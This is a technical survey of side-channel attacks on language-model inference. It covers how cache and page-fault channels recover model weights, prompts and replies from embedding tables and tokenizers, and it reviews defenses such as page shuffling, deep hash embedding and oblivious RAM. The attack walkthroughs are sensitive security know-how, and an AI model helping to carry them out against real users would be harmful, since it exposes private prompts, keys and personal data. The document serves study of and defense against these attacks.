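*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hostile host can use the page-fault channel to attack the weights of a network inside Intel SGX. SGX's threat model already assumes an attacker who controls memory mapping and processor scheduling (Wang and Oswald, 2024, *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*).

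Activation functions, the functions that a network applies to each neuron's value, can run different code for different ranges of values. If the code for two ranges touches different pages, the host can tell which range a value fell in. By changing one input and running the network again, it can find the point where the value crosses from one range to the other. For a crossing at a known threshold *c*,

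*wx* + *b* = *c*

A function with two known thresholds, *c*₁ and *c*₂, gives two such equations. Subtracting one from the other gives *w* = (*c*₁ − *c*₂)/(*x*₁ − *x*₂), and *b* follows. Hua and colleagues could not recover both values from a single threshold at zero.

Spielman and colleagues recovered the first layer of their test network but had less success with deeper layers, mainly because some common activation functions reveal too little. The first layer also allows a binary search, which halves the range of possible crossing points at each step, while deeper layers need a slower search that may miss small weights. They suggest replacing the missed weights with a fixed value, since these probably contribute little to the result. HyperTheft, another attack on protected networks, infers weights from patterns in encrypted memory.

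### Why large language models are different targets

Most of these attacks recovered information that the makers of open language models now publish. For example, anyone who downloads Llama 3.2 1B gets its layer sizes and weights.

The makers of closed models keep these details secret, but the earlier methods are poorly suited to such models. A language model usually does its matrix multiplications on a GPU, so an attacker can't observe them by monitoring a CPU library. Training every candidate architecture would also be far too expensive. Mohammadi and colleagues cite estimates of more than $100 million for training a model such as GPT-4, so even 16 candidates would be unaffordable. The search might be easier than it was for ResNet-50, because a language model typically repeats nearly the same block and has fewer distinct sizes to find. One of its matrix dimensions is the number of tokens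 being processed, so a similar attack on a model running on a CPU might reveal the length of a prompt.

The weight attacks need inputs that the attacker can adjust in small steps, but a text model accepts only token IDs, each with a fixed vector. Llama's feed-forward layers have no biases, so there is no ratio of weight to bias to recover. Their activation function is also smooth and rarely outputs an exact zero. Even without these obstacles, searching separately for each of a model's billions of weights would be too slow to be practical.

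The weights of a closed model on rented hardware are still worth protecting, as are those of an open model that a company has trained further on private data. Language models designed to skip inactive neurons also still leak information when they skip zeros, but Jo and colleagues use that leak to recover text rather than weights.

### Defenses against model theft

Yan and colleagues judged that having the matrix library divide matrices into blocks more simply would make Cache Telepathy only slightly harder, and that abandoning blocks would make the library unreasonably slow. They recommended dividing the last-level cache between programs, which Intel processors already support, or using new cache designs. They expected the new designs to reduce speed moderately but did not measure the effect. A defense against the attack of Hua and colleagues has to hide memory addresses as well as data.

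*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) addresses theft by an attacker who can read GPU memory directly and so doesn't need to infer anything from timing. The paper assumes that the model owner's software is safe, but that an attacker can copy the GPU's memory or tap PCIe, the link between the CPU and GPU. Serving software normally stores weights in large continuous blocks, in a predictable order, so the copied data is easy to reassemble.

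CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the weights over random 2 MB pages of GPU memory. It can reshuffle the pages while the model runs. The addresses the model uses stay the same, so its calculations don't change. CloakLM also fills the PCIe link with meaningless traffic to slow down copying.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the defense cut the share of memory ranges stored in contiguous physical pages from 91.41% to 2.38%. In about eight hours, the researchers could reassemble up to 11 GB of model data from a memory copy without the defense, but no more than about 64 MB with it. They also tested an attack on the PCIe link, but only by simulating the traffic of a small image classifier. Loading the layers in random order reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90% to about 50%, no better than guessing between its two classes.

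The extra traffic added 9.1 seconds to loading the 8-billion-parameter model and 35.5 seconds to loading a 30-billion-parameter one. Each shuffle took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. Jain and colleagues found no measurable slowdown between shuffles, and overall performance stayed stable with one shuffle every 1,500 steps. At 25 milliseconds a step, a shuffle would happen every 37.5 seconds, so if the model has to stop for the whole shuffle, it would be idle about 4% of the time. By comparison, Jain and colleagues cite an added delay of roughly 10–20% for confidential computing, which gives stronger protection.

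The extra PCIe traffic only slows the attack, increasing the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to over eight minutes. The shuffling is more useful, but the test attack reassembled the pages by trying different orders until the model gave a known correct answer. An attacker could instead compare the pages with a public model. If the stolen model is a lightly modified version of Llama, many of its pages should closely resemble the originals, which could reveal their order.

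## Embedding-table lookups

An attacker spying on a conversation usually gets only one chance to identify each token, but one chance can be enough when the target is the embedding table, because the address of a single memory read can identify the token.

In the notation of Gao and colleagues, the embedding of the *i*-th token in a text is

*E*ᵢ = *W*[*t*ᵢ]

where *W* is the embedding table and *t*ᵢ is the token's ID. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models they attacked, has 4,096 numbers in each row. At two bytes per number, a row takes up 8,192 bytes, or 128 cache lines of 64 bytes. The rows follow one another in order. If a spy learns that the model read the line 8,200,000 bytes into the table, dividing by 8,192 and rounding down gives 1,000, the token's ID. The other 127 lines of that row give the same answer, so the spy needs to watch only one of them.

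Compressing the embedding table gives little protection. Even at four bits per number, a token's row would fill at least 32 cache lines, which normally wouldn't be shared with another token's row. Gao and colleagues tested tables stored at 8, 16 and 32 bits per number, and the quality of the recovered text barely changed.

### Reading a reply as the model writes it

The attack relies on how local software loads a model. Most programs *memory-map* the model file, so the operating system loads each page only when the program first needs it. This speeds up loading, but it also lets a spy program that can read the file share the embedding table's pages. In Gao and colleagues' scenario, the spy program is hidden inside a useful app from an ordinary app store.

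The attacker uses Flush+Reload to monitor one cache line in every row of the embedding table. Standard Flush+Reload failed completely on a recent Intel processor because the prefetcher caused more than 5.6 million false hits per second. The researchers found a way around this. They also split the vocabulary among several threads because one thread would have taken too long to check every row.

The result is a list of token IDs with the time of each hit. Hits come in a dense burst while the model processes a prompt, then more slowly during the reply, at about one per generated token and in the same order as the reply's tokens.

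The rhythm also helps to find errors. On the test machine, the small model Phi-3.5-mini generated about 100 tokens a second, so genuine hits came about 10 milliseconds apart, while false hits came at random times. If *f*₀ is the number of tokens per second and *T*ₖ is the time of the *k*-th hit, the spy can measure each gap in units of the normal interval:

gap = *f*₀ × (*T*ₖ − *T*ₖ₋₁)

If the hits come at 0, 10, 20 and 40 milliseconds, the last gap is twice as long as the others, which suggests that the spy missed a token at about 30 milliseconds. If they come at 0, 10, 14 and 20 milliseconds, the hit at 14 is probably false because it splits a normal 10-millisecond gap.

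Gao and colleagues trained a language model to fill in missing tokens based on context and remove false ones. They made the training data from ordinary text by giving its tokens regular timestamps, deleting some at random and inserting others, so they didn't need recordings from the victim's machine.

The prompt is harder to reconstruct than the reply because the cache hits for its tokens arrive out of order. The order hardly matters for "Is asthma hereditary?", but the same tokens can also form sentences with opposite meanings, such as "A chased B" and "B chased A". A second model, trained to put the prompt's tokens in order, uses the recovered reply as a guide. Chatbots often repeat part of the question, which makes this easier.

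### How much text the attack recovered

The main test ran llama.cpp with its default settings on a desktop with an Intel 13900K processor and an NVIDIA RTX 3060 graphics card. It covered five sets of prompts and five models with 3 to 10 billion parameters. One measure was Levenshtein similarity, which is 100% when the recovered text matches the original exactly and falls as more characters must change to make them match. Another was cosine similarity, which uses a language model to compare the meanings of the two texts.

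On average, Levenshtein similarity was 94.8% for replies and 82.7% for prompts, and cosine similarity was 98.7% and 98.0%. (The paper's abstract has the two cosine figures the wrong way round.) But the prompts averaged only 24 tokens, and accuracy fell sharply as they got longer. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Prompt set | Average prompt length (tokens) | Levenshtein, reply | Levenshtein, prompt | Cosine, prompt |
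|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 12 | 96.9% | 91.4% | 99.0% |
| UltraChat | 19 | 98.9% | 89.5% | 99.2% |
| SIQA | 30 | 97.6% | 73.6% | 96.6% |
| ChatGPT-Roles | 48 | 99.6% | 72.3% | 99.0% |
| SQuAD2 | 180 | 90.4% | 33.2% | 94.3% |

Results for the other four models were about as poor on SQuAD2, where prompts averaged 183 to 209 tokens and Levenshtein similarity was between 32.2% and 34.4%. This is unsurprising, since 12 different tokens can be ordered in about 479 million ways and 200 in about 10³⁷⁵. The recovered prompts still had roughly the right meaning, but an attacker couldn't rely on their exact wording.

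Gao and colleagues also report an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.1% for replies and 99.9% for prompts, counting a trial as successful if cosine similarity was above 0.77. They chose that threshold by asking 100 people to judge 50 reconstructed sentences. Above it, most participants thought the reconstruction had captured the private content.

This is a weak test of the cache attack on prompts, because the second model can usually infer the prompt from the recovered reply. Given only the reply, with no prompt tokens from the cache, it scored an ASR of 95.8%, compared with 99.7% when it had both. Adding the prompt tokens improved the wording much more, raising Levenshtein similarity from 55.2% to 76.2%. The unordered prompt tokens alone had an ASR of 29.3%, although a person would learn a good deal from seeing "asthma" and "hereditary" in such a list.

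The evidence for replies is stronger. Removing the repair model lowered Levenshtein similarity by only 10.3 percentage points, so most of the text came directly from the cache. Keeping the model but withholding the timing data lowered similarity slightly more, by 12.7 points.

The researchers then tested the attack on ten popular programs for running models, using 20 sample prompts and each program's default settings. It worked on all ten, including Ollama, LM Studio and GPT4All, when the models ran on the CPU. When the models used a GPU, it worked on all but Hugging Face's Transformers library, which looked up embeddings on the GPU. The default settings were those of early 2025, and some may have changed since.

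The attack also worked on Windows 11, in a Debian container and on two other Intel desktop processors. Gao and colleagues didn't test AMD processors. They reported the problem to the developers of the affected software.

### Watching only a few hundred tokens

*Spill The Beans* (Adiletta and Sunar, 2025) also used Flush+Reload on the embedding table, but its spy program checked only a chosen list of tokens in turn. A short list misses most of the vocabulary, while a long one takes so long to check that the model's other memory traffic pushes rows out of the cache before the program returns to them. The best compromise was about 200 tokens.

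For ordinary English, they chose common words from film scripts. Word frequencies are very uneven, so a short list covers a large share of most texts. They then put questions from Quora to Llama 3.1 8B, running in llama.cpp with an NVIDIA RTX 2070 Super graphics card. The spy recovered up to about 40% of the tokens in a single reply. That is far less than Gao and colleagues recovered, probably in large part because the list was so short. The missing words would also tend to be rare ones, such as names and illnesses, which attackers often want.

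The method is better suited to passwords and other random strings. Adiletta and Sunar tested it on API keys, which programs use to log in to online services. A user might paste a key into a prompt and ask for a script that uses it, and the model would repeat the key in its reply. The keys in the test were hexadecimal, so they used only a small part of the vocabulary. The 250 most useful tokens covered 86.3% of a key on average but covered a whole key only 1.4% of the time.

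The spy could recover 80–90% of a key from one exchange, on average. To get the rest, it had to wait for the key to appear again and watch for different tokens. Recovering a full key took 66 exchanges with 50 tokens on the list and nine with 400. Even an incomplete key could be dangerous, because three missing hexadecimal digits in known positions would leave only 4,096 possibilities to try.

Adiletta and Sunar's attack worked even though the model was running on the GPU and the spy could see only the CPU's cache. The spy was probably watching ordinary CPU reads, because llama.cpp keeps its embedding table on the CPU. In that case the attack doesn't need unified memory, an NVIDIA feature that lets the CPU and GPU use the same data and keeps their copies consistent. Adiletta and Sunar, who were puzzled by the result, suspected that the attack did depend on unified memory, which might have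 made the GPU's reads visible from the CPU. They didn't test this more complicated explanation.

### Does moving the lookup to a GPU help?

The CPU attack should fail if the embedding lookup runs on a separate graphics card, which has its own memory and caches. The failed attack on the Transformers library supports this, though it is only one program. If the unified-memory explanation is right, some programs might still leak after the lookup moves to the graphics card, so this is worth testing directly.

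Moving the embedding table to the GPU uses some GPU memory. For Llama 3.1 8B, the table takes up about 1.05 GB, nearly a tenth of the 12 GB on the graphics card that Gao and colleagues used. The extra memory use could be smaller for models that use the same table to score the next token, since the GPU needs those values anyway.

An attacker who can run programs on the same GPU might still learn something about the tokens. Gao and colleagues suggest Invalidate+Compare, a GPU cache attack that doesn't need a timer, but they didn't try it. Many rows of the embedding table share each cache set, so the attack would at best leave the attacker with a long list of possible tokens. The CPU would also still convert tokens back into text, which leaks separately.

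The CPU and GPU on Apple's chips share a *system-level cache*. *SLAC* (Xu, Roy and colleagues, 2026) showed that an ordinary CPU program on an Apple M1 can use this cache to observe embedding lookups on the GPU. The attack uses a form of Prime+Probe, so the spy program doesn't need to share the model's memory pages.

The M1's cache has 4,096 sets and 128-byte lines. In TinyLlama, one of the two models that Xu and colleagues tested, each row of the embedding table is 4 KiB, so it fills 32 lines and touches a block of 32 sets. The spy can tell which of the 128 blocks the model used, but with a vocabulary of 32,000, about 250 tokens share each block.

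The attacker chooses among them by running a copy of the same language model and picking the token that best continues the text recovered so far. The researchers simplified the task by considering only the 3,000 most common tokens, which left about 23 candidates per block for TinyLlama and about 12 for GPT-2 Medium. These tokens made up more than 95% of the text in the test prompts.

The spy identified the right block about 99% of the time. The language model then chose a token from each block, and 70.5% to 85.3% of the tokens in the replies were correct. When the spy could also run code on the GPU, it could fill the cache faster and with less noise, and accuracy rose to between 75.7% and 88.9%. An early mistake tends to cause later ones, because each guess depends on the text before it.

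Xu and colleagues also tried to identify a single keyword in each prompt, either one of 1,000 diseases or one of 100 stock symbols. The CPU-only spy found the right one 76.3% to 81.2% of the time, and the spy with GPU access 91.5% to 94.8%. The spy had a list of all the possible keywords, and every prompt contained exactly one of them, but an attacker can't count on either condition with real prompts.

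This shows that putting the lookup on a GPU isn't a complete defense when the GPU shares a cache with the CPU. The attack would probably be harder on larger models. An embedding row in Llama 3.1 8B would touch 64 sets, leaving only 64 distinguishable blocks of about 2,000 tokens each. The spy must also measure just before and after each lookup, which may be difficult from a separate program. Xu and colleagues expect the attack to work, with some adjustment, on the M2 and larger versions of the M1, but are less sure about the M3, which manages GPU memory differently.

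Encrypting the data doesn't hide the lookups. *Palermo* (2024) describes an outside memory provider who can see the address of every request but not the data. Such an attacker could run common language models, record the addresses each token produces, and match them to the victim's.

In *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning*, Umar, Marathe and colleagues (2025) used the last-level cache to find which entry a program inside Intel SGX had read from a small embedding table for product recommendations. But they checked only 25 cache sets, averaged ten measurements for each, and used the table's physical address to prepare the attack.

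### Stopping programs from sharing the table

The simplest defense against Flush+Reload is to turn off memory mapping and copy the model into private memory. The spy can still open the file, but it sees a different physical copy. In tests by Gao and colleagues, this made llama.cpp take 17% longer to load a model. Memory use also rose by nearly 32% when two or more copies of the program were running, since they could no longer share the file's pages.

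They describe this as a significant loss of performance, but it seems minor for one person running one model. The delay occurs only when the model loads, and the extra memory matters only to people who run several copies.

Some operating systems can undo this protection by merging identical pages from different programs to save memory. The spy could load its own copy of a public model and wait for the system to merge it with the victim's. A user who turns off memory mapping should therefore turn off page merging too. Adiletta and Sunar say that disabling page merging is generally not recommended because it reduces performance, though that concern applies mostly to servers running many similar virtual machines.

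Gao and colleagues prefer access control, which would let only approved programs share a model file's pages. This keeps the benefits of memory mapping, but none of the local programs they studied had such a control. Ordinary file permissions offer a basic version if the model runs under a separate user account and other accounts can't read the file. But on a personal computer, most apps run under the same account and can read the same files. Page merging could also get around this defense.

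Without shared pages, an attacker must use methods such as Prime+Probe, which can barely distinguish one embedding-table row from another in the L1 cache. In the last-level cache, many rows share each set, and the attacker doesn't know where the operating system has placed them in physical memory. Intel's Cache Allocation Technology can partition the last-level cache between programs, but consumer processors generally lack it.

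Adiletta and Sunar also suggest reading random rows as decoys, so that the spy can't tell which token the model used. They didn't test this, and results from Apple's chips suggest that a few decoys wouldn't be enough. Xu and colleagues recovered more than 70% of TinyLlama's tokens even with about 23 candidates for each, all of them common tokens. A language model could rule out random decoys from the whole vocabulary more easily, because they would often make no sense in the sentence.

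### Computing embeddings instead of looking them up

A more thorough solution makes the addresses independent of the token. The program can read the whole table every time and keep only the row it needs, but this is slow. It can also use oblivious RAM (ORAM), which moves data to a new random place after each access so that the pattern of addresses reveals nothing useful. *Palermo* proposes hardware to make ORAM faster and notes that the messaging app Signal already uses ORAM to help users find their contacts privately.

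*Deep hash embedding* gets rid of the table altogether. Kang, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Embed Categorical Features without Embedding Tables for Recommendation*, designed it to save memory in systems that recommend videos and other products, where a table may need a row for each of a billion items. It first puts the ID *x* through about a thousand simple hash functions of the form

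*y*ᵢ = ((*a*ᵢ*x* + *b*ᵢ) mod *p*ᵢ) mod *m*

where the constants *a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ are different for each function and *m* is about a million. It then scales the results to lie between −1 and 1 and feeds them into a small neural network, which produces the embedding. The network uses all its weights in the same order for every ID, so the memory addresses don't reveal which ID it is processing.

Umar and colleagues were the first to test this as a defense for a language model. They used GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters, on an Intel server processor inside SGX. With one request at a time, a 256-token prompt and 128 tokens of output, the average times were:

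| Method | Processing the prompt | Each generated token |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lookup, unprotected | 183.7 ms | 37.2 ms |
| Reading the whole table | 534.7 ms | 57.1 ms |
| Path ORAM | 3,355.5 ms | 51.5 ms |
| Circuit ORAM | 250.8 ms | 38.6 ms |
| Deep hash embedding | 190.0 ms | 38.9 ms |

Deep hash embedding added 3.4% to prompt processing time and 4.6% to the time for each generated token. Circuit ORAM, which suits software better than Path ORAM, was very slightly faster for generated tokens but much slower for prompts, because it has to process their tokens one at a time. With 8 or 12 simultaneous requests, deep hash embedding was faster for both.

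Judging by its dimensions, the replacement network would have about 15 million weights, compared with more than 51 million numbers in the table. This helps explain why running the network is so much faster than reading the whole table.

The main drawback is that someone who downloads a model can't simply switch this defense on. In practice, the company that publishes the model would have to build it in. Umar and colleagues had to retrain all of GPT-2 Medium, because training only the new embedding network didn't give good results. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 15.0 afterwards, compared with 14.6 for a model retrained in the same way with its original table. That is a small loss, but GPT-2 Medium is very small by current standards, and the result may not carry over to larger models.

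Deep hash embedding also protects only the embedding lookup. Umar and colleagues assume that users convert text to token IDs and back on their own trusted device. That assumption fails on a laptop that runs the whole model, because the tokenizer and detokenizer share the processor with the spy process.

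## Tokenizers and detokenizers

The tokenizer's lookups on the CPU can expose the prompt, and the detokenizer's can expose the reply. Protecting the embedding table, for example by moving its lookups to a graphics card, doesn't prevent either leak.

### How table lookups spell out a prompt

Byte-pair encoding uses two tables. The vocabulary table maps each piece of text to an ID, and the merge table ranks the pairs of pieces that the tokenizer may join. For each word, the tokenizer looks up the single characters in the vocabulary table. For each merge, it looks up the adjacent pairs in the merge table and joins the pair with the lowest rank number.

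In the example that Lee and colleagues use, the word "BPE" with a space in front (written "_BPE"), the steps are:

| Pass | Pieces | Adjacent pairs | Pair joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | _, B, P, E | _+B, B+P, P+E | _+B (rank 426) |
| 2 | _B, P, E | _B+P, P+E | P+E (rank 1,687) |
| 3 | _B, PE | _B+PE | None |

An observer who sees only addresses can follow this process. The software lays out both tables when it starts and doesn't move them, so the observer can work out in advance which address holds which entry. The vocabulary lookups then reveal the characters "_", "B", "P" and "E". The merge lookups show which pairs the tokenizer considered, but not which one it joined. The next pass reveals the joined pair, because the tokenizer can look up "_B" with "P" only if it has already joined "_" and "B". The same text always leads to the same merges, so the observer can replay the procedure to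 recover the tokens.

If the trace were perfect, the character lookups alone would reveal the prompt. Real traces have gaps, but the merges give the observer a second chance to identify a missing character.

Some tokenizers, including Llama 3.1's by default, skip the merges when a whole word is already in the vocabulary. An attacker then has fewer lookups to observe, but a single vocabulary lookup identifies the whole word.

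### Prompts from a confidential virtual machine

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) uses these lookups to recover prompts from a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX. The attacker is a hostile host using the page-fault channel.

The attack targets llama.cpp, which keeps its vocabulary in a hash table. A public hash function assigns each piece of text to one of several thousand lists. The tokenizer reads through that list until it finds a match, so the last entry it reads is normally the matching one. In one example, it reads the entries for " Gener" and "thereum" before it finds " World".

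The page-fault channel alone is too coarse to identify that entry, because Llama 3.2's 128,256 tokens occupy 2,175 pages, or about 59 per page. The host also checks which 64-byte lines of the page are in the processor's cache. TDX returns no useful data when the host tries to read protected memory, but the attempt takes longer if the virtual machine has recently used that line. The host also watches a page that the tokenizer uses after every lookup, which shows where one lookup ends and the next begins.

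The host must first find out which page holds which tokens. Hornetz and colleagues did this by sending the model about 4,000 prompts and watching which pages it accessed. This took roughly six hours, and the mapping stayed valid until the program restarted.

The researchers then tried to recover 500 single-sentence questions, each from a single use. llama.cpp looks up many fragments that never become tokens, so the raw trace of a question beginning with "Please" also contains pieces such as "eas" and "lease". A language model, GPT-5 nano, picked out the prompt from the trace. In a second test, the researchers used 500 invented customer profiles as prompts and counted a detail as recovered only if it appeared word for word in the raw trace.

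| Result | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Average Levenshtein similarity, questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions less than 50% similar | 26 of 500 | 14 of 500 |
| Social Security numbers recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Full credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |

The attack preserves the order of a prompt's tokens because a tokenizer processes text from beginning to end. This is an advantage over spying on the embedding table, where Gao and colleagues recovered the tokens in a jumbled order. Knowing the order should help most with long prompts, although tests on single-sentence questions don't show whether it does.

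In the tests, a one-core virtual machine ran both the tokenizer and the model on the CPU. Moving the model to a GPU wouldn't have protected the tokenizer, which would still have run on the CPU. A busy server that tokenizes several prompts at once might be harder to attack, because the prompts' lookups would overlap. The attacker also has to know the tokenizer's vocabulary, but companies that adapt a public model usually keep its vocabulary unchanged.

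In November 2025, Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel and six companies that rely on confidential computing for private AI, including Apple, Google and OpenAI. Intel replied in a security notice, *TDXRay* (2026), that software inside the virtual machine can prevent this type of attack by following Intel's guidance on side channels, which leaves prevention to tokenizer developers.

### A reply seen through 64 cache sets

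An ordinary program on a laptop can't cause page faults in another program, so Weiss and colleagues had much less information. Their spy program shares a processor core with the model software and tries to read the model's replies.

The spy uses Flush+Reload on the tokenizer's shared code to know when to look. In a test with simulated decoding, it detected 97.66% of 1.2 million calls to that code, with no false alarms. Even at that rate, if the misses are independent, a 32-token passage has only a 47% chance of being captured without gaps.

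The table that holds the text of each token is private, so the spy uses Prime+Probe on the L1 cache to see which of its 64 sets the lookup touched. If each entry takes up *E* bytes and the table starts at the beginning of a page, the entry for token *r* begins in set

*c* = ⌊(*rE* mod 4,096) / 64⌋

Hornetz and colleagues give the size of each entry in llama.cpp's table as 40 bytes. Token 1,000's entry would then begin 40,000 bytes into the table and 3,136 bytes into a page, which would place it in set 49. The entries for tokens 1,512 and 2,024 would also be in set 49, because 512 entries fill exactly five pages and the pattern then repeats.

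Phi-3-mini, one of the two models tested, has about 32,000 tokens, so about 500 share each of the 64 cache sets. Identifying one token takes about 15 bits of information (log₂ 32,000), but the set provides at most 6 (log₂ 64). Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, or about 2,000 per set. A classifier that Weiss and colleagues trained to identify a token from its trace alone was right less than 1% of the time.

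A language model has to supply the missing nine bits, which is plausible because language is so predictable. The version of GPT-2 Medium that Umar and colleagues retrained had a perplexity of about 15, meaning it was as unsure of the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely ones. That is 3.9 bits of uncertainty, so six clean bits from the cache would often be enough to identify the token, as long as the text recovered so far was right.

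The measurements are noisy, though. To prepare, the spy sends the model prompts of its own, records a trace for each token of the replies, and sorts tokens with similar traces into 64 groups. It assigns new traces to the right group only about 75% of the time. A language model trained for the purpose then translates the sequence of groups into text, 32 tokens at a time, using the previous passage as context.

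Weiss and colleagues tested the attack on a laptop and a desktop with Intel processors from the 8th and 11th generations, and with two tokenizer libraries, llama.cpp's and Hugging Face's. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether each reconstruction revealed meaningful, accurate information about the original. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share that it accepted. The ranges below cover the four combinations of computer and library:

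| Type of reply | Model | ASR, first 32 tokens | ASR, whole reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat (UltraChat) | Phi-3-mini | 55.2–61.6% | 84.0–87.4% |
| General chat (UltraChat) | Llama 3 | 25.5–44.5% | 56.7–74.8% |
| Medical advice (ChatDoctor) | Phi-3-mini | 63.9–84.7% | 90.1–92.9% |
| Medical advice (ChatDoctor) | Llama 3 | 34.2–51.9% | 59.8–81.2% |
| Computer code (Code-Alpaca) | Phi-3-mini | 84.9–90.2% | 88.4–95.9% |
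| Computer code (Code-Alpaca) | Llama 3 | 50.1–81.6% | 49.4–86.9% |

Llama 3 did worse throughout, as its larger vocabulary would suggest. The type of text also mattered, because medical replies and code are more repetitive than general chat, so the language model can guess more of them.

The judge's instructions were lenient. For general chat, they allowed it to accept even a partial match in topic, structure or style. It passed a sentence about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome that the attack had reconstructed as one about cyanobacteria and fungi. For code, Weiss and colleagues describe the standard as having the same functionality, but the instructions allowed the judge to accept code on the same general topic. The one medical reply they show opens with a stock greeting, and an attacker gains nothing by recovering that greeting.

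Character-level similarity is a stricter measure. It appears in the main results as an edit distance, for which lower would be better, but the numbers only make sense as similarities. For Phi-3-mini on the desktop with llama.cpp, the figure for the first 32 tokens of general chat is 79.4%, which can't be an average distance because 40.4% of those passages were within a distance of 10%. The similarity for whole replies in the same setting is 83.3%, compared with the 94.8% that Gao and colleagues averaged from the embedding table on other prompts and hardware. The attack recovered 18.4% of the 32-token openings exactly, but only about 0.5% of the whole replies.

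Most of these tests also weren't live attacks. The researchers recorded 50 traces of each token and combined them to build traces for existing texts. They ran one live test, on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act as a personal assistant on the user's computer. The ASR for the first 32 tokens was 30.1%, compared with 61.6% in the matching controlled test. On a 13th-generation Intel processor, where prefetching causes more interference, the controlled test gave 38.4% for Phi-3-mini and 32.0% for Llama 3. A live attack on a recent computer would probably do worse than either result, since it would face both live conditions and the added interference from prefetching.

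Weiss and colleagues call their approach more universal than earlier attacks, and in one respect it is, because it needs no access to the model file and works wherever the embedding lookup happens. But the spy must share a core with the model software, which rules out computers without simultaneous multithreading, and must be able to send prompts to the same running program. Many local model servers accept prompts from any program on the machine. Requiring a password would make the attack's preparation much harder.

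### Restarting the program or reshuffling its tables

Both attacks depend on tables that stay in one place. Restarting the program moves them and forces the attacker to prepare again, which helps more the longer preparation takes. Hornetz and colleagues needed six hours, so a daily restart would be worthwhile against their attack, but they also describe a way to test many tokens at once, which would reduce the number of prompts from 4,000 to about 120. Weiss and colleagues needed only 250 prompts and about six minutes to come close to their best results for Phi-3-mini on the laptop. A user who restarted the model every hour could still be exposed to that attack for 54 minutes of each hour, and would have to wait for the model to load each time.

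Training the language model that reconstructs the text took much longer, up to six hours for opening passages and four days for the rest. The long training time doesn't protect the user, because the attacker can save the recordings and decode them later.

Reshuffling the detokenizer's table in memory would avoid the wait. At 40 bytes per entry, Llama 3's table takes about 5 MB, so a program could probably shuffle it between replies, leaving a spy no time to send 250 prompts. Weiss and colleagues suggest reshuffling but didn't test it. They expect it to make an attack harder rather than prevent it, since the spy can prepare again after each shuffle. Frequent shuffling should still help a lot against an ordinary program, but it wouldn't hide repetition within a reply, because a repeated token would touch the same cache set each time.

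A hostile host is harder to stop. It might be able to watch the shuffle itself and follow the entries to their new places.

### Two kinds of oblivious RAM

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) solves that problem. It guarantees that an observer can't tell two lookup sequences of the same length apart by their addresses.

A *tree ORAM* stores the entries in a binary tree and assigns each one to a random path from the root to a leaf. To look up an entry, the program reads everything on its path, assigns the entry to a new random path and writes the data back. The observer sees only that the program read a random path. But the program needs a list of which entry is on which path, and a lookup in an ordinary list would reveal which entry it wanted. So it stores the list in a smaller tree, that tree's list in a still smaller one, and so on. With *N* entries, the work per lookup grows roughly as (log *N*)².

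A *square-root ORAM* keeps the entries and some dummy entries in one array, in a secret random order, and has a small working area called a stash. For each lookup, the program reads the whole stash. If the entry isn't there, the program fetches it from the array and copies it to the stash. If the entry is there, the program fetches an unused dummy from the array instead. Either way, the observer sees one array read from a random position that the program hasn't used since the last shuffle.

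The drawback is that the program has to reshuffle the whole array whenever the stash fills up, which happens after √*N* lookups in the standard design. Llama 3.1's vocabulary and merge tables have about 408,000 entries in total, so √*N* is about 639. The tokenizer makes about 15.5 lookups per token, so it would have to stop and reshuffle about every 41 tokens.

Lee and colleagues tested two kinds of oblivious RAM (ORAM) on Llama 3.1's tokenizer. A tree ORAM made the tokenizer 19.3 times slower, and a standard square-root ORAM made it 114.1 times slower. Without reshuffling, the square-root version made it 3.6 times slower.

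Hornetz and colleagues had themselves tried a tree-based oblivious table, which took 53 to 369 times as long per token as an ordinary table, depending on the maximum length of text it could store. They called this slowdown acceptable, but Lee and colleagues cite the same figures as proof that the method is impractical.

The two groups are considering prompts of different lengths. The oblivious lookups still took only microseconds. If each one takes 5 microseconds, a 100-token prompt would need about 8 milliseconds of lookups, which nobody would notice. A 16,000-word prompt would need about 1.4 seconds, while Llama 3.1 8B normally starts its reply to a prompt of that length in 0.87 seconds. A defense for short questions has therefore been available since *TDXRay*, but people now often give models long documents and large amounts of code.

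### How OTRO hides the cost

Because a tokenizer never changes its tables, Lee and colleagues' system, OTRO, can keep many copies of them without having to synchronize changes. Each copy is in a different secret order. One copy handles lookups until its stash is full, then another takes over while the first is reshuffled in the background.

OTRO also uses a stash with room for 16,000 entries, instead of 639 for Llama 3.1. Scanning it takes about 2 microseconds per lookup, but one copy then lasts for about 1,000 tokens. Finally, OTRO splits a long prompt into chunks, so the CPU can tokenize one chunk while the GPU processes the previous one. This leaves time to reshuffle used copies. Llama 3.1 8B needs 29 copies with this overlap, and would need 111 for its longest prompts without it.

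The researchers tested OTRO in a TDX virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. For prompts of 100,000 words, the first token of the reply arrived 2.4% sooner than with an unprotected tokenizer for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and 4.1% sooner for Gemma 3 12B. OTRO gained this time by overlapping tokenization with the GPU's work, while the unprotected system tokenized the whole prompt before the GPU started. An unprotected tokenizer could overlap the work in the same way and would then probably be slightly faster than OTRO.

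For 2,000-word prompts, OTRO took 1.8 to 2.1 times as long as the unprotected system because there was too little GPU work to overlap with the lookups, though the total was still only about a quarter of a second. On a server handling many requests with Llama 3.1 8B under light load, the slowest 1% of requests waited at least 27.7% longer than the unprotected system's slowest 1% for 4,000-word prompts and 13.0% longer for 16,000-word ones. Under heavy load, the difference fell to between 3.3% and 4.4%, and the server completed almost as many requests as it did without OTRO. The claim that OTRO matches unprotected speed therefore holds for very long prompts and nearly holds for busy servers, but people sending shorter prompts to a quiet server will wait slightly longer.

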